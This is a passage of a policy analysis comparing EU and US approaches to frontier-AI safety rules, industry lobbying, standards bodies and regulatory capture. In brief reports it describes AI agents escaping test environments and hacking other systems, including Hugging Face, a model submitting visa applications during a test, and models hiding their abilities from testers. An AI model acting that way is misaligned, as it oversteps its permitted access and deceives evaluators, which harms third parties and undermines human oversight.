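The companies did not mention this request in their public papers. In its paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, Google asked only that the list "reflect risks that can be effectively mitigated at the model level". In *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, Microsoft asked for the code to leave out risks that arise when someone builds a model into a larger product. Both requests could justify dropping discrimination, but someone relying on the register would not have known that the companies had explicitly asked for this.

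The change closely matches Google's request, but the Act's definition of systemic risk could also explain it. The definition covers risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Discrimination isn't specific to those capabilities, since a small, old model can also discriminate against job applicants. A careful lawyer could therefore have removed discrimination from the list without hearing from Google.

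CDT thought this reading was too narrow. In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), it pointed out that the Act's introductory text gives harmful bias and discrimination as an example of the risks in question. Seven members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act also objected, writing to the Commission that assessing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Their letter is some evidence of what lawmakers had intended, though they were only seven of those who voted on the Act.

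Microsoft next tried to move a second risk, harmful manipulation, to the optional list. Its *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* made much the same argument as before, that manipulation depends on how a product uses a model, so developers can't measure it well in the model itself. The chairs rejected this argument and kept manipulation on the compulsory list in the final code.

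Companies disagreed about which risks the code should list, so Google and Microsoft don't represent the whole industry, even on this provision. Hugging Face, which hosts and develops open AI models, criticized the selected risks in both the first and third drafts. In its comments, *EU AI Act*, it favored focusing on more immediate concerns over trying to predict the technology years ahead.

Signatories still have to consider whether their models create other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. But each developer decides for itself whether discrimination qualifies, and it has more work to do if it decides that it does, so we expect few developers to add it.

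### Who must bring in outside evaluators?

The first draft gave developers a broad but vague duty to ensure "sufficient" independent expert testing before releasing a model with systemic risk. The chairs listed questions they hadn't settled, such as when outside testing would be unnecessary and who would be qualified to do it.

The chairs explained what happened next in a note in the second draft. Some participants wanted stricter requirements, while others wanted outside testing to be entirely voluntary. Developers said that there were too few experienced evaluators and feared that the rule would become a disguised system of pre-approval. The chairs responded with a compromise:

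- **When it applies.** The duty covered a given risk only if the developer could not show that its model added nothing to the risk from models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself.
- **If nobody is available.** A developer that searched early and in good faith without finding a qualified evaluator could test the model itself and explain why.
- **What the results mean.** The developer had to report the outside findings but remained free to disagree with them.

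The chairs also set out what evaluators should get, including enough time, access to the model and freedom to report independently. Without these terms, a two-day test by an evaluator barred from disclosing the findings could much more easily have counted as "sufficient". The second draft was therefore narrower than the first, but it gave evaluators more protection in the cases it covered.

Google and Microsoft continued to oppose compulsory outside assessment. Google argued that it contradicted the Act and could expose intellectual property. Microsoft asked the chairs to encourage outside assessment instead of requiring it, because the Act's introductory text allows internal or external testing as appropriate. Industry bodies called the third draft's outside assessments "burdensome", according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

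The companies lost on the main point, because the final code requires independent outside evaluations, with the two exemptions in the table, as the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also describes. The exemption for similar models is sensible, because testing a model nearly identical to one already tested produces little new information. The exemption for developers that can't find an evaluator is easier to abuse, because a developer that doesn't want outsiders could set terms so demanding that every evaluator declines, and then test the model itself.

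The scope also shrank in a less obvious way. The third draft called for independent "systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations", while the final version requires only the evaluations to be independent. An outside evaluator might test whether a model helps someone make a weapon, for example, without judging whether the developer was right to call the remaining risk acceptable.

### Other requests that companies won

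Companies got changes they wanted in parts of the code other than the two provisions above. The second draft gave signatories numerous "key performance indicators" to meet. Google said these would distract from safety and create "perverse incentives". The third draft removed them all, and the chairs said they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead.

On copyright, the second draft called for due diligence on datasets bought or obtained from others. Google asked for these checks to be subject to "reasonable efforts". The third draft made this change and used Google's phrase, calling for developers to make "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about whether the people who collected the data had respected website owners' instructions. It added that developers did not have to check each work.

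However, the investigation overstated one copyright change. It reported that the third draft had replaced a ban on using models to infringe copyright with a promise of reasonable efforts. But signatories still had to prohibit infringing uses in their terms of use, except for free and open-source models. The promise of reasonable efforts applied to stopping models from memorizing and repeating protected works. The mistake doesn't affect the finding on discrimination, but it is a good reason to check the investigators' claims against the drafts.

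### What the drafts can and can't prove

Together, the drafts and the lobbying papers show that large companies won at least three requests, on discrimination, performance indicators and dataset checks, and lost at least two, on making outside evaluation voluntary and on manipulation. The surviving papers cover only some of what companies asked for, so these counts can't be used to calculate a success rate.

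The drafts don't show why the chairs made a change. The chairs received hundreds of submissions, and other participants may have made the same request for different reasons. Under Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, the discrimination change has the clearest evidence of industry action, but people still disagree about what the Act required and whether lobbying caused the change.

The feedback on the drafts and the records of meetings are better evidence of who shaped the code. According to correspondence on AsktheEU, a website for requesting EU documents, a researcher named Mateus Carvalho asked the Commission for them in December 2025. He listed 354 feedback forms on the first draft alone, and minutes of five workshops. In February 2026 the Commission asked him to narrow his request to 15 documents. He objected that this was too few for research, and the Commission later sent him 17 attachments.

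If every feedback form were public, anyone could count how many participants wanted discrimination removed and see what reasons they gave. But the forms would not show influence exerted in private meetings with the Commission, or any requirements the chairs never proposed because they expected developers to reject them.

The final code had substantive requirements, so if companies captured it, the capture was weak. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, judged that the code's safety chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices". Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) found in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act pays relatively little attention to malicious misuse of AI agents, while the code requires extensive measures against it. Bitkom (2025), a German technology association, thought the final code was simpler and closer to the Act than the early drafts, but still wanted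 less bureaucracy.

The code is also firmer than California's law in one important way. A signatory's safety framework must be at least "state-of-the-art", according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, so a developer can't comply by following a weak plan it wrote itself. But each developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the state of the art depends partly on what other developers do. If they all cut back on testing, the standard could fall.

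### The standards committee that fell behind

The Act relies on a second, slower form of co-design for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The law presumes that a company meets a duty if it follows the matching European technical standard. In 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards, and their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts them.

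In January 2025 the campaign group that later investigated the code counted 143 members on the committee, 55 percent of them from companies or consultancies. Most of the people writing the tests therefore work for businesses that will have to pass them, or that advise those businesses. This majority is not evidence of capture, because standards committees need engineers and most engineers with the right experience work for companies.

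The committee missed its original deadline of April 2025. In *Simplifying the EU's Digital Rulebook*, German industry asked the EU to postpone the high-risk duties by at least 24 months and to link them to the availability of standards. Companies had a fair complaint, because without standards they would have had to guess what regulators would accept.

On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed changes to EU digital laws, including the AI Act, as Frankfurt School's *Anhang zum Positionspapier* (2026) records. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, gave its final approval in June 2026. The main high-risk duties will now apply from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2026, a delay of 16 months. Those for AI inside products such as machinery will apply from August 2, 2028, a year later than planned. Industry had asked for longer delays.

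There is no evidence that anyone on the committee stalled on purpose. But a company that wanted to avoid a duty could have delayed the standard by raising another technical objection at each meeting, without having to weaken it. The Act let the Commission write its own specifications if standards were missing, but lawmakers postponed the duties instead. By contrast, the duties for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, as planned, so developers gained nothing by delaying the code.

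The postponement also makes the change on discrimination more serious. Leaving discrimination to the high-risk rules is reasonable, since they cover both the company that makes a hiring tool and the employer that uses it. But those rules won't apply until the end of 2027, so for more than two years after the code came out, neither its compulsory list nor the high-risk duties would cover discrimination, though ordinary laws against it still apply.

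According to the preamble of the third draft, the code might serve only until a harmonised standard existed. In that case, a standards committee like JTC 21 would take over from the 13 independent experts, and companies could do more of the drafting themselves.

### Signatures and enforcement

By July 30, 2025, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic had committed to signing the code, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, a project page about the drafting. Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice* reported that Google still worried the code would slow approvals and expose trade secrets. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of the code.

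Meta's refusal to sign the code didn't remove its duties under the Act, but for a year the Commission could do little to enforce them against anyone. Its enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026. It can now demand information, test models and order a developer to withdraw one from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $300 million, 300 times California's maximum for a single violation.

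These powers are useful only if officials can judge what developers tell them. The chairs of the safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and to pay much more for technical experts. They also wanted regular reviews of the code, for example every two years.

The first large test may come soon. On December 4, 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web had reported in October that some lawyers thought the Act's research exemption put such testing outside the Commission's authority.

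That legal question matters for the code because its signatories agreed to assess and reduce risks during development, before a model goes on sale. Every version of the code included loss of control on its compulsory list. If the exemption covers these incidents, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to more than the Commission can enforce. If it doesn't, the Commission can ask whether the two companies kept their commitments, and fine them if they broke the Act.

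## What have US developers and the federal government agreed since 2026?

The US government has no law for frontier AI comparable to the EU's AI Act, under which the European Commission can fine developers, and has relied on voluntary agreements. Since June 2026 it has asked developers to show officials new models before release, and six companies have promised to hire auditors and monitor their models more closely. Breaking these promises carries no legal penalty of its own, but the government has used existing powers to keep some models off the market.

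### Early access to new models

At the start of June, President Trump signed an executive order called Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

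In August the administration invited companies to review a draft of the framework. The public has not had that chance, and The Information (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November.

Notice and comment would have made the draft public. Outsiders also can't compare successive drafts, as they could with the EU code. Officials have a good reason to keep some details secret, since a published test of whether a model can help build biological weapons might help someone build them. But they could say who decides whether a model is safe to release, and how a developer can appeal, without revealing any test.

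The system has also been less voluntary than the order suggests. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice.

These events are evidence that developers don't simply set their own terms. A company that has seen officials pull a rival's product will be more reluctant to refuse them access to its next model. But a threat without published criteria does badly on workability, because developers can't tell what they must do to avoid a withdrawal. It also lets officials go easier on companies they like, which outsiders would struggle to prove.

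### A standards body that lost its government supervisor

Meanwhile, developers were designing their own standards body. In July, Demis Hassabis proposed a body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) that would test unreleased models for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. He expected its funding to "likely mostly come from industry" because it would need world-class experts and a lot of computing power, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

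The White House considered a public-private version that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, and officials drafted an executive order. The plan stalled after the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, publicly opposed it, according to 李's Chinese account of The Information's reporting, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government got more involved.

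Three leading developers sought federal oversight, and two other technology companies helped to prevent it. The two companies' role is a better candidate for capture than anything the three developers did, but the evidence is incomplete. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Officials may have had their own reasons to reject it, and Trump had dismissed warnings about AI risk as "hoaxes". To meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, a critic would have to show that the two executives changed officials' minds.

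On September 24, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three developers would create a standards body "without government oversight". They tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. By early December, news outlets had not reported a launch.

According to 李, the Authority would support outside testing before release and write standards for reporting safety incidents. It would also certify auditors and spell out how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments. The companies had not decided whether the Authority would test models itself, who could join, or how it would divide the work with the federal government's testing center. They also have not set out any enforcement powers, so we don't know what would happen to a member that ignored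 the Authority's standards.

Meta and many developers of open models would probably be outside the first round of evaluations. The Authority could include them later if their models met a capability standard, which it would write. Its founders would therefore help decide which of their competitors it evaluates, which is one reason some smaller developers distrust the plan.

The working group has considered well-known outsiders to lead the Authority, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. Paul Christiano, a possible scientific adviser, sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises the federal testing center. His ties to OpenAI don't mean his advice would favor the company, but they illustrate how few experts in this field have no connection to AI companies. The working group had not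 yet approached everyone on its list.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already had a joint safety organization, the Frontier Model Forum, which they founded with Microsoft. Someone who had worked with the Forum doubted that another body would solve much, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes create institutions in response to public concern about a risk. The Authority's founders could address this objection by giving it a power the Forum lacks, such as publicly naming any developer that releases a model that failed the Authority's tests.

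### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

On September 29 Trump met technology executives at the White House and signed a one-page accord with six of them. They represented Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The accord contains four commitments, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, and the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技, in *特朗普给AI立规矩* (2026), describe:

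- **Internal controls.** Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. The accord emphasizes cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats.
- **An internal team.** Its staff make sure that the controls and monitoring work.
- **An outside auditor.** The auditor assesses independently whether they work.
- **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the internal team and the auditors.

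The companies also agreed to meet regularly to write standards and best practices. This makes the accord full co-design, because the signatories will write the more detailed rules they then follow.

No member of Congress, independent scientist or public representative signed the accord, though House Speaker Mike Johnson attended the meeting. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign either. Trump said he would name a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise" and would consult the industry before choosing someone to oversee the accord.

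According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the White House announced no way of enforcing it. Trump said that outsiders would find it "very hard" to get into such complex models, which is the usual argument for relying on companies' knowledge. That argument supports asking developers how to test a model, but it doesn't explain why a company that breaks its promise should face no penalty.

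The accord states that it may make sense to turn its steps into law "over time", and Zuckerberg told reporters that it was a start. It could be sensible for companies to try out the controls first and for lawmakers then to require the ones that work. But the accord could also reduce the pressure for a law, and it does not specify which results would lead to one.

The promises could still have legal consequences in other ways. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive consumers, and it has long treated some broken public promises as deception. Duball points out that Trump left the commission out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. The omission may mean little, because he was talking about people who use models to do harm, not companies that break the accord.

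California law could also make the accord's audits enforceable. If a large developer includes them in the safety framework that SB 53 requires, it must carry them out or risk a penalty. But including them is optional, so its lawyers may advise leaving them out.

Private lawsuits might matter more. The plaintiffs in a California class action seek to hold OpenAI responsible for its agent's hack of Hugging Face, and argue that the agent's autonomy is no defense. In such a case, an auditor's warning that the board ignored could be damaging evidence. That possibility gives companies a reason to act on warnings, but also a perverse incentive to hire auditors who word them gently.

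An internal team achieves little if executives don't listen to it. Duball relays a New York Times report, published on the day of the accord, that OpenAI had ignored its own staff's concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face hack. Boeing had a similar problem with the 737 MAX. The accord addresses this problem with a board committee, which should help if the internal team can go to the directors without asking executives first, as inspectors of nuclear plants could.

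### The December deadlines

The September text had no dates. On December 3 the six companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on some, which Stan lists from a White House statement:

- **By December 31, 2026:** form the internal team, hire the auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.
- **By January 31, 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls in place.
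- **Also by January 31:** "aim" to hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review whether the company is complying.

The government published these commitments, so journalists can ask each company in January whether it has met them. The companies also moved much faster than a US agency usually does. If they meet the first deadline, they will have hired auditors about three months after signing the accord.

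They moved this quickly partly by putting off the hardest question, which is what the controls must cover. *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (IT之家, 2026) reports that the controls are supposed to monitor models in "critical areas", but nobody has fully defined these. If a company decided that they include cyberattacks and biological weapons but not models that hide their abilities from testers, its auditor could truthfully report that every control works, even though the company had no control for that kind of deception.

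The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because companies must hire auditors a month before they must have standards for the auditors to check. This would help if the auditors used the month to criticize the draft standards. But each company will still set its own minimum, so six companies could pass their audits by meeting six different standards. California has the same problem, but it at least requires companies to publish their plans.

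### The powers the government kept

The administration's Super Intelligence Force, a task force named after the government's preferred term for AI, negotiated these dates. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force formally adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. That period ends on February 12, 2027. The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models.

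Its first case involved an Anthropic model that had submitted visa applications during a test. The task force's leaders then warned all developers that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Emil Michael, a senior defense official and one of the vice chairs, is building a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards).

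The demand covers more than California's law does, because a federal system for reporting hacks would presumably include near misses like the Hugging Face hack.

The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, so the demand has little formal backing. But developers had seen the Commerce Department act against Anthropic in June and have to assume that it could do so again. The threat somewhat resembles a penalty default, except that officials decide each time whether to act. Developers may comply out of caution, or bet that a government that wants AI to grow quickly won't punish them for reporting late.

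The government also has its own testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI could make the federal government less dependent on developers' advice, but some members of the Standards Authority's working group doubt that the center has the resources to test increasingly complex models.

The center's independence is also in doubt. According to a November news report, federal AI testing staff answer informally to the White House. The White House also negotiated the accord and wants it to succeed, so if the center found a dangerous flaw in a signatory's model, officials might prefer to settle the matter quietly. They might also press the testers to be harsh on a company that had criticized the president. The report doesn't show that either has happened, and a president is entitled to direct executive agencies. A link to the White House could also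 help, since a warning about a dangerous model is more useful if someone powerful hears it.

The bigger problem is that the arrangement is informal. If a law set out who can instruct the testers and when they must report their findings, Congress and the courts could check much more easily whether officials had interfered.

### Who should write the standards?

Critics of self-regulation sometimes underrate the developers' case. Congress is at an impasse and Trump opposes federal AI legislation, so a public regulator with legal powers is unlikely soon. The developers also employ many of the people who know how to test frontier models, and they can pay for the computing that large tests need. Three of them first sought a body with federal oversight, which suggests they did not only want to escape regulation. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment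 on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" but notes that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

This is a good argument for preferring the accord to nothing, but a weaker one for preferring it to a law, because the industry helps determine whether a law is possible. Zuckerberg and Huang opposed the public-private body and then signed a pledge that the government does not enforce.

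Supporters of public regulation want the government to set the standards instead. *A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance*, a plan from the Washington advocacy group ARI, proposes that a federal regulator set minimum safety standards after considering industry practice, the government's technical analysis and independent research. Once set, the standards could never be lowered. In an emergency that the standards didn't cover, the government could intervene, subject to prompt review by a judge. The plan would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

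The ban on lowering standards would fix a clear weakness of the state laws, which let developers loosen their own plans. It could also make it hard to replace a test that seems strict today but turns out to measure nothing useful, so the regulator would need a way to do that without a dispute over whether the new test was weaker. The emergency power compares well with what happened in June, since a developer that disagreed could quickly put its case to a judge. But the regulator would still learn much of what it knows from developers, so having the government write the rules would reduce the problem of biased advice without removing it.

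Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, went further, telling NPR that "robust legal liability", regulation and a change in the race between developers were the only way to reduce the harm from AI, because Americans live with the consequences of the developers' decisions. The accord is open to this objection because nobody signed it specifically on behalf of the people who would be hurt. The president's signature at the end is different from having someone take part in the negotiations who understands the tests and wants them to be stricter, though his supporters can say that, as an elected official, he represents the public.

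On June 2, the day after the executive order, OpenAI published a blueprint that would write state laws such as SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act into federal law and then override the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The blueprint would also strengthen CAISI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders that week, and Representatives Obernolte and Trahan were circulating a bipartisan draft bill.

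The blueprint would move the drafting of AI safety rules from state legislatures to Congress and a federal agency. It would make the duties in the state laws national and protect them from the administration's attacks on state regulation, which would be a gain. But those laws had already lost their audits and most of their penalties by the time they passed, and under the blueprint states could no longer restore them. A federal law would be much safer if it set a minimum and let states go beyond it. More money for CAISI would also help, though it wouldn't change whom the testers answer to.

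None of these plans looks close to becoming law. In September, Johnson said the proposals in an earlier House report on AI had been "rendered obsolete" by technical progress, and he called consensus "elusive".

### Who should pay for the standards?

The Council on Foreign Relations article mentioned earlier proposes a compromise that doesn't depend on choosing between industry and government. Its authors are Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy. Nguyen was the chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, and Tabassi advised the federal standards agency before moving to the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. They would divide the work of a standards body into three parts, with separate structures and money:

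1. **Specification** means deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean. For example, someone has to decide how much help with a biological weapon is too much. Only non-industry money would pay for this.
2. **Infrastructure** means the shared equipment and software for running tests. AI companies would pay for it, perhaps through an existing engineering group such as MLCommons.
3. **Evaluation** means testing a particular model and reporting the result.

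They worry mainly about repeating the experience of credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. An evaluator that depends on developers' fees has a similar reason to please them. Whoever writes the specification has even more influence than the evaluator, because a lenient specification makes every later test lenient, even if the tester is honest.

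The Standards Authority would combine some of the work that the separated-funding proposal would keep separate. Its founders are frontier developers, and it would write standards, certify the auditors who apply them, and might also run tests. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI also welcomed Appia, a project that will write open specifications that third parties can use to check whether models and applications meet standards. Under the separated-funding proposal, a project like Appia could not take money from OpenAI or any other AI company.

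The first of the proposal's two difficulties is funding. A fee on AI companies would be the obvious source, but under the proposal "no dollar generated by an AI company" should influence specifications. Congress could fund the body from general taxes, but could then cut its budget if the body displeased it. Foundations could pay, but some of the largest donors to AI safety made their fortunes in technology.

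The second difficulty is that separate funding doesn't give the people writing specifications the knowledge they need. They would still have to ask developers which tests are feasible, and developers could still slant their answers. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which had the best record of the earlier bodies, took its money from the industry it inspected. Separate funding therefore looks helpful but not sufficient, and probably less important than access.

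The article also treats access as a serious problem. Evaluators now work with a developer's permission, under a confidentiality agreement, one release at a time. A developer that disliked a harsh report could refuse access to the next model. The article also notes that a body with access to every developer's unreleased models would be a prime target for spies, and that its findings could themselves be military secrets. FINRA never faced that problem. Security is therefore a real reason to involve the government, but it is also the easiest excuse for publishing nothing.

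They add that the public wouldn't trust a body that studied only what companies and security agencies fear and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. That concern applies to the accord, which emphasizes hacking and weapons and is overseen by a task force led by an intelligence chief. A narrow focus on catastrophe is defensible for a first agreement, but no one who chose it spoke for workers or consumers.

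### Comparison with INPO and FINRA

The table sets the two new arrangements beside features that seem to have helped the earlier industry-run bodies.

| Feature | INPO and FINRA | Joint Commitment | Planned Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Every nuclear operator joined INPO; law makes nearly all brokerage firms join FINRA | Six companies, by choice | Three founders; other members undecided |
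| Who inspects | The body's own staff, with engineers from other companies at INPO | An auditor that each company hires | Auditors it certifies, and perhaps its own testers |
| Regulator in the background | Yes, with legal powers over the companies | A task force, backed by powers meant for other purposes | None planned |
| Penalties | Dearer insurance and a report to the regulator at INPO; fines and expulsion at FINRA | None in the text | Not set out |
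| Shared losses | Nuclear companies in effect insure one another | None | None planned |
| Who sees the results | Chief executives at INPO; the public can search FINRA's misconduct records | Each company's board | Undecided |

The new arrangements lack most of these features, but some gaps matter less than others. INPO also began as a voluntary body run by the industry, so starting that way does not rule out success. Its advantages were access to every plant and real consequences for a bad inspection.

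The accord is weakest on the second point. When an auditor finds that a control has failed, the report goes to a committee of the company's directors, who may fix the problem or decide that the launch date matters more. None of the accord's four commitments requires anyone to send a bad audit to the government, although some failures might count as incidents under the task force's planned reporting system.

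The companies and the task force could close much of this gap without waiting for Congress. They could agree that auditors must tell CAISI about any serious fault that remains unfixed after, say, 30 days, and the administration could say in advance how it would respond. The government has shown that it can have a model withdrawn within days, but no rule connects that power to the auditors' findings.

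## Do AI safety rules shut out competitors?

Smaller AI companies worry that safety rules will protect the large developers that help write them. Studies of banking and online advertising show that regulation can give big companies an advantage over small ones. Researchers have not yet measured this effect for AI rules. Most of the evidence on AI companies' influence shows them trying to weaken rules rather than use them against rivals.

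### How a strict rule can help large companies

Large companies can bear fixed compliance costs more easily than small ones. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams, technical staff and government contacts to get through a complex certification process. Start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder.

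Suppose, for illustration, that a rule costs every developer $10 million a year. The table shows that cost as a share of revenue, with and without an exemption for companies that earn less than $500 million, the threshold California uses for its heaviest duties.

| Yearly revenue | Everyone complies | Exemption below $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 10% | 0% |
| $499 million | 2% | 0% |
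| $500 million | 2% | 2% |
| $20 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The exemption removes the heaviest burden, but a company at the $500 million threshold still pays 40 times as large a share of its revenue as the biggest company. The exemption also makes growth less attractive. If a company keeps 20 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit, it has to grow from just under $500 million to about $550 million in revenue to earn back the $10 million compliance cost. Its owners might prefer to sell it to a large developer that already complies, which would leave the market more concentrated. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by phasing in the duties as revenue rises.

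How much a fixed cost matters also depends on the developer's other costs. An economist told Wei and colleagues that the idea of regulatory barriers "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". This is right for the largest models, since a fixed cost of $10 million would add only 1 percent to a $1 billion run. But the same $10 million would add half again to the costs of a company that gets close to the frontier for $20 million, perhaps by building on someone else's model.

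A rule can also favor one company's way of working. Suppose it requires developers to monitor users' requests for signs of misuse. A developer that runs its model on its own servers may do this already. But the developer of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, can't see what people do with their copies, so the rule would in effect ban open-weight models without mentioning them. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law, so that they avoid new spending while their competitors have to catch up.

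A company can benefit from controlling who counts as qualified. In July 2026, according to Axios, OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed a US-led international forum that would certify countries, companies and safety standards. The forum would use access to frontier models and markets to make countries and companies comply. A developer that couldn't get a certificate might lose its customers even if its model was safe.

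### Large banks that estimated their own risk

Bank regulators have already let banks measure the risks that determine how strictly they are regulated. Banks must fund part of their lending with their owners' money, called capital, so that the owners absorb losses first. Banks generally prefer to hold less capital than regulators want.

Under Basel II, an international standard that Germany introduced in 2007, a bank could keep the old, broad risk categories or use its own models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default. A lower estimate meant a lower capital requirement. Supervisors had to approve each model, and the necessary systems cost so much that only the largest banks took this option.

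Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used the German central bank's records of individual loans to check the estimates. The large banks moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved the models. A company could therefore have one loan from a bank whose capital requirement for the loan depended on its estimate and another from a bank whose requirement did not yet depend on it. Both banks were estimating the chance that the company would default within a year.

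Banks' estimates of default risk were 22 to 29 percent lower when the estimates affected their capital requirements. The researchers compared estimates for the same company in the same year, so differences between borrowers can't explain the gap. The banks also charged similar or higher interest on the loans they rated as safer, which suggests that they knew about the risk. They underestimated defaults most when they had the most to gain, such as when they were short of capital. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, an increase of 76 percent.

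The large banks then increased their lending by about 9 percent relative to banks that stayed with the old system. Small banks did not have to pay for the new models, but they missed a discount that their bigger rivals could afford to apply for.

The research is good evidence that a flexible rule can become weaker and favor large companies at the same time. It doesn't prove that those companies captured the drafting, because it covers what banks did under the rule, not who persuaded regulators to write it that way. It also doesn't establish whether the reform did more harm than good, since some of the extra lending may have been useful.

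An AI rule could repeat the problem if it let developers with approved testing teams skip outside evaluation. The second draft of the EU code came close, because one of its triggers for outside testing was that the developer lacked the expertise to assess a risk itself. Large developers could then evaluate their own models while small ones paid outsiders. Cheating would also be harder to detect than in banking. Some borrowers default every year, so researchers could compare the banks' estimates with actual defaults, but catastrophic AI failures should be much too rare for such a comparison.

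### A privacy law that helped Google and Facebook

Large companies can gain from a rule they did not write. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, enforced since May 25, 2018, limits how companies collect and share personal data and allows fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide revenue.

In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) followed more than 27,000 popular websites through 2018 and recorded which outside vendors each site used for services such as advertising, hosting and audience measurement. They browsed through a connection that made them appear to be in France, so that the law would cover their visits.

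A week after enforcement began, the websites' use of vendors had fallen by 15 percent. Sites were more likely to keep the largest vendors, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17 percent. Vendors owned by Google and Facebook gained the most. The use of advertising vendors fell by 24 percent, and concentration among them rose by 25 percent.

Google and Facebook did not write this law, and the French regulator later fined both over their use of cookies. They benefited because of websites' choices. A site that risks a large fine for sharing data has a reason to work with fewer companies and to keep those with the best products or lawyers. Concentration rose whether or not a site asked visitors for consent, which suggests that the sites' choices mattered more than the visitors'.

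Much of the effect was temporary. By the end of 2018, overall vendor use and concentration had returned to their earlier levels, although advertising was still 6.3 percent more concentrated. Regulators issued few fines that year, so websites may have become less careful about complying. The long-run figures are less reliable than the initial drop, because vendor use had been growing for years and the researchers had no clean comparison group. Three-quarters of the initial drop happened within two days around the deadline. The data cover market shares but not prices, so they don't show whether websites paid more.

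AI customers could behave the same way. A bank choosing between two equally safe models may buy the one with a government certificate, because that choice is easier to defend if something goes wrong. In that case, an exemption could even hurt a small developer by leaving it without the certificate customers want.

### What studies of AI companies' influence have measured

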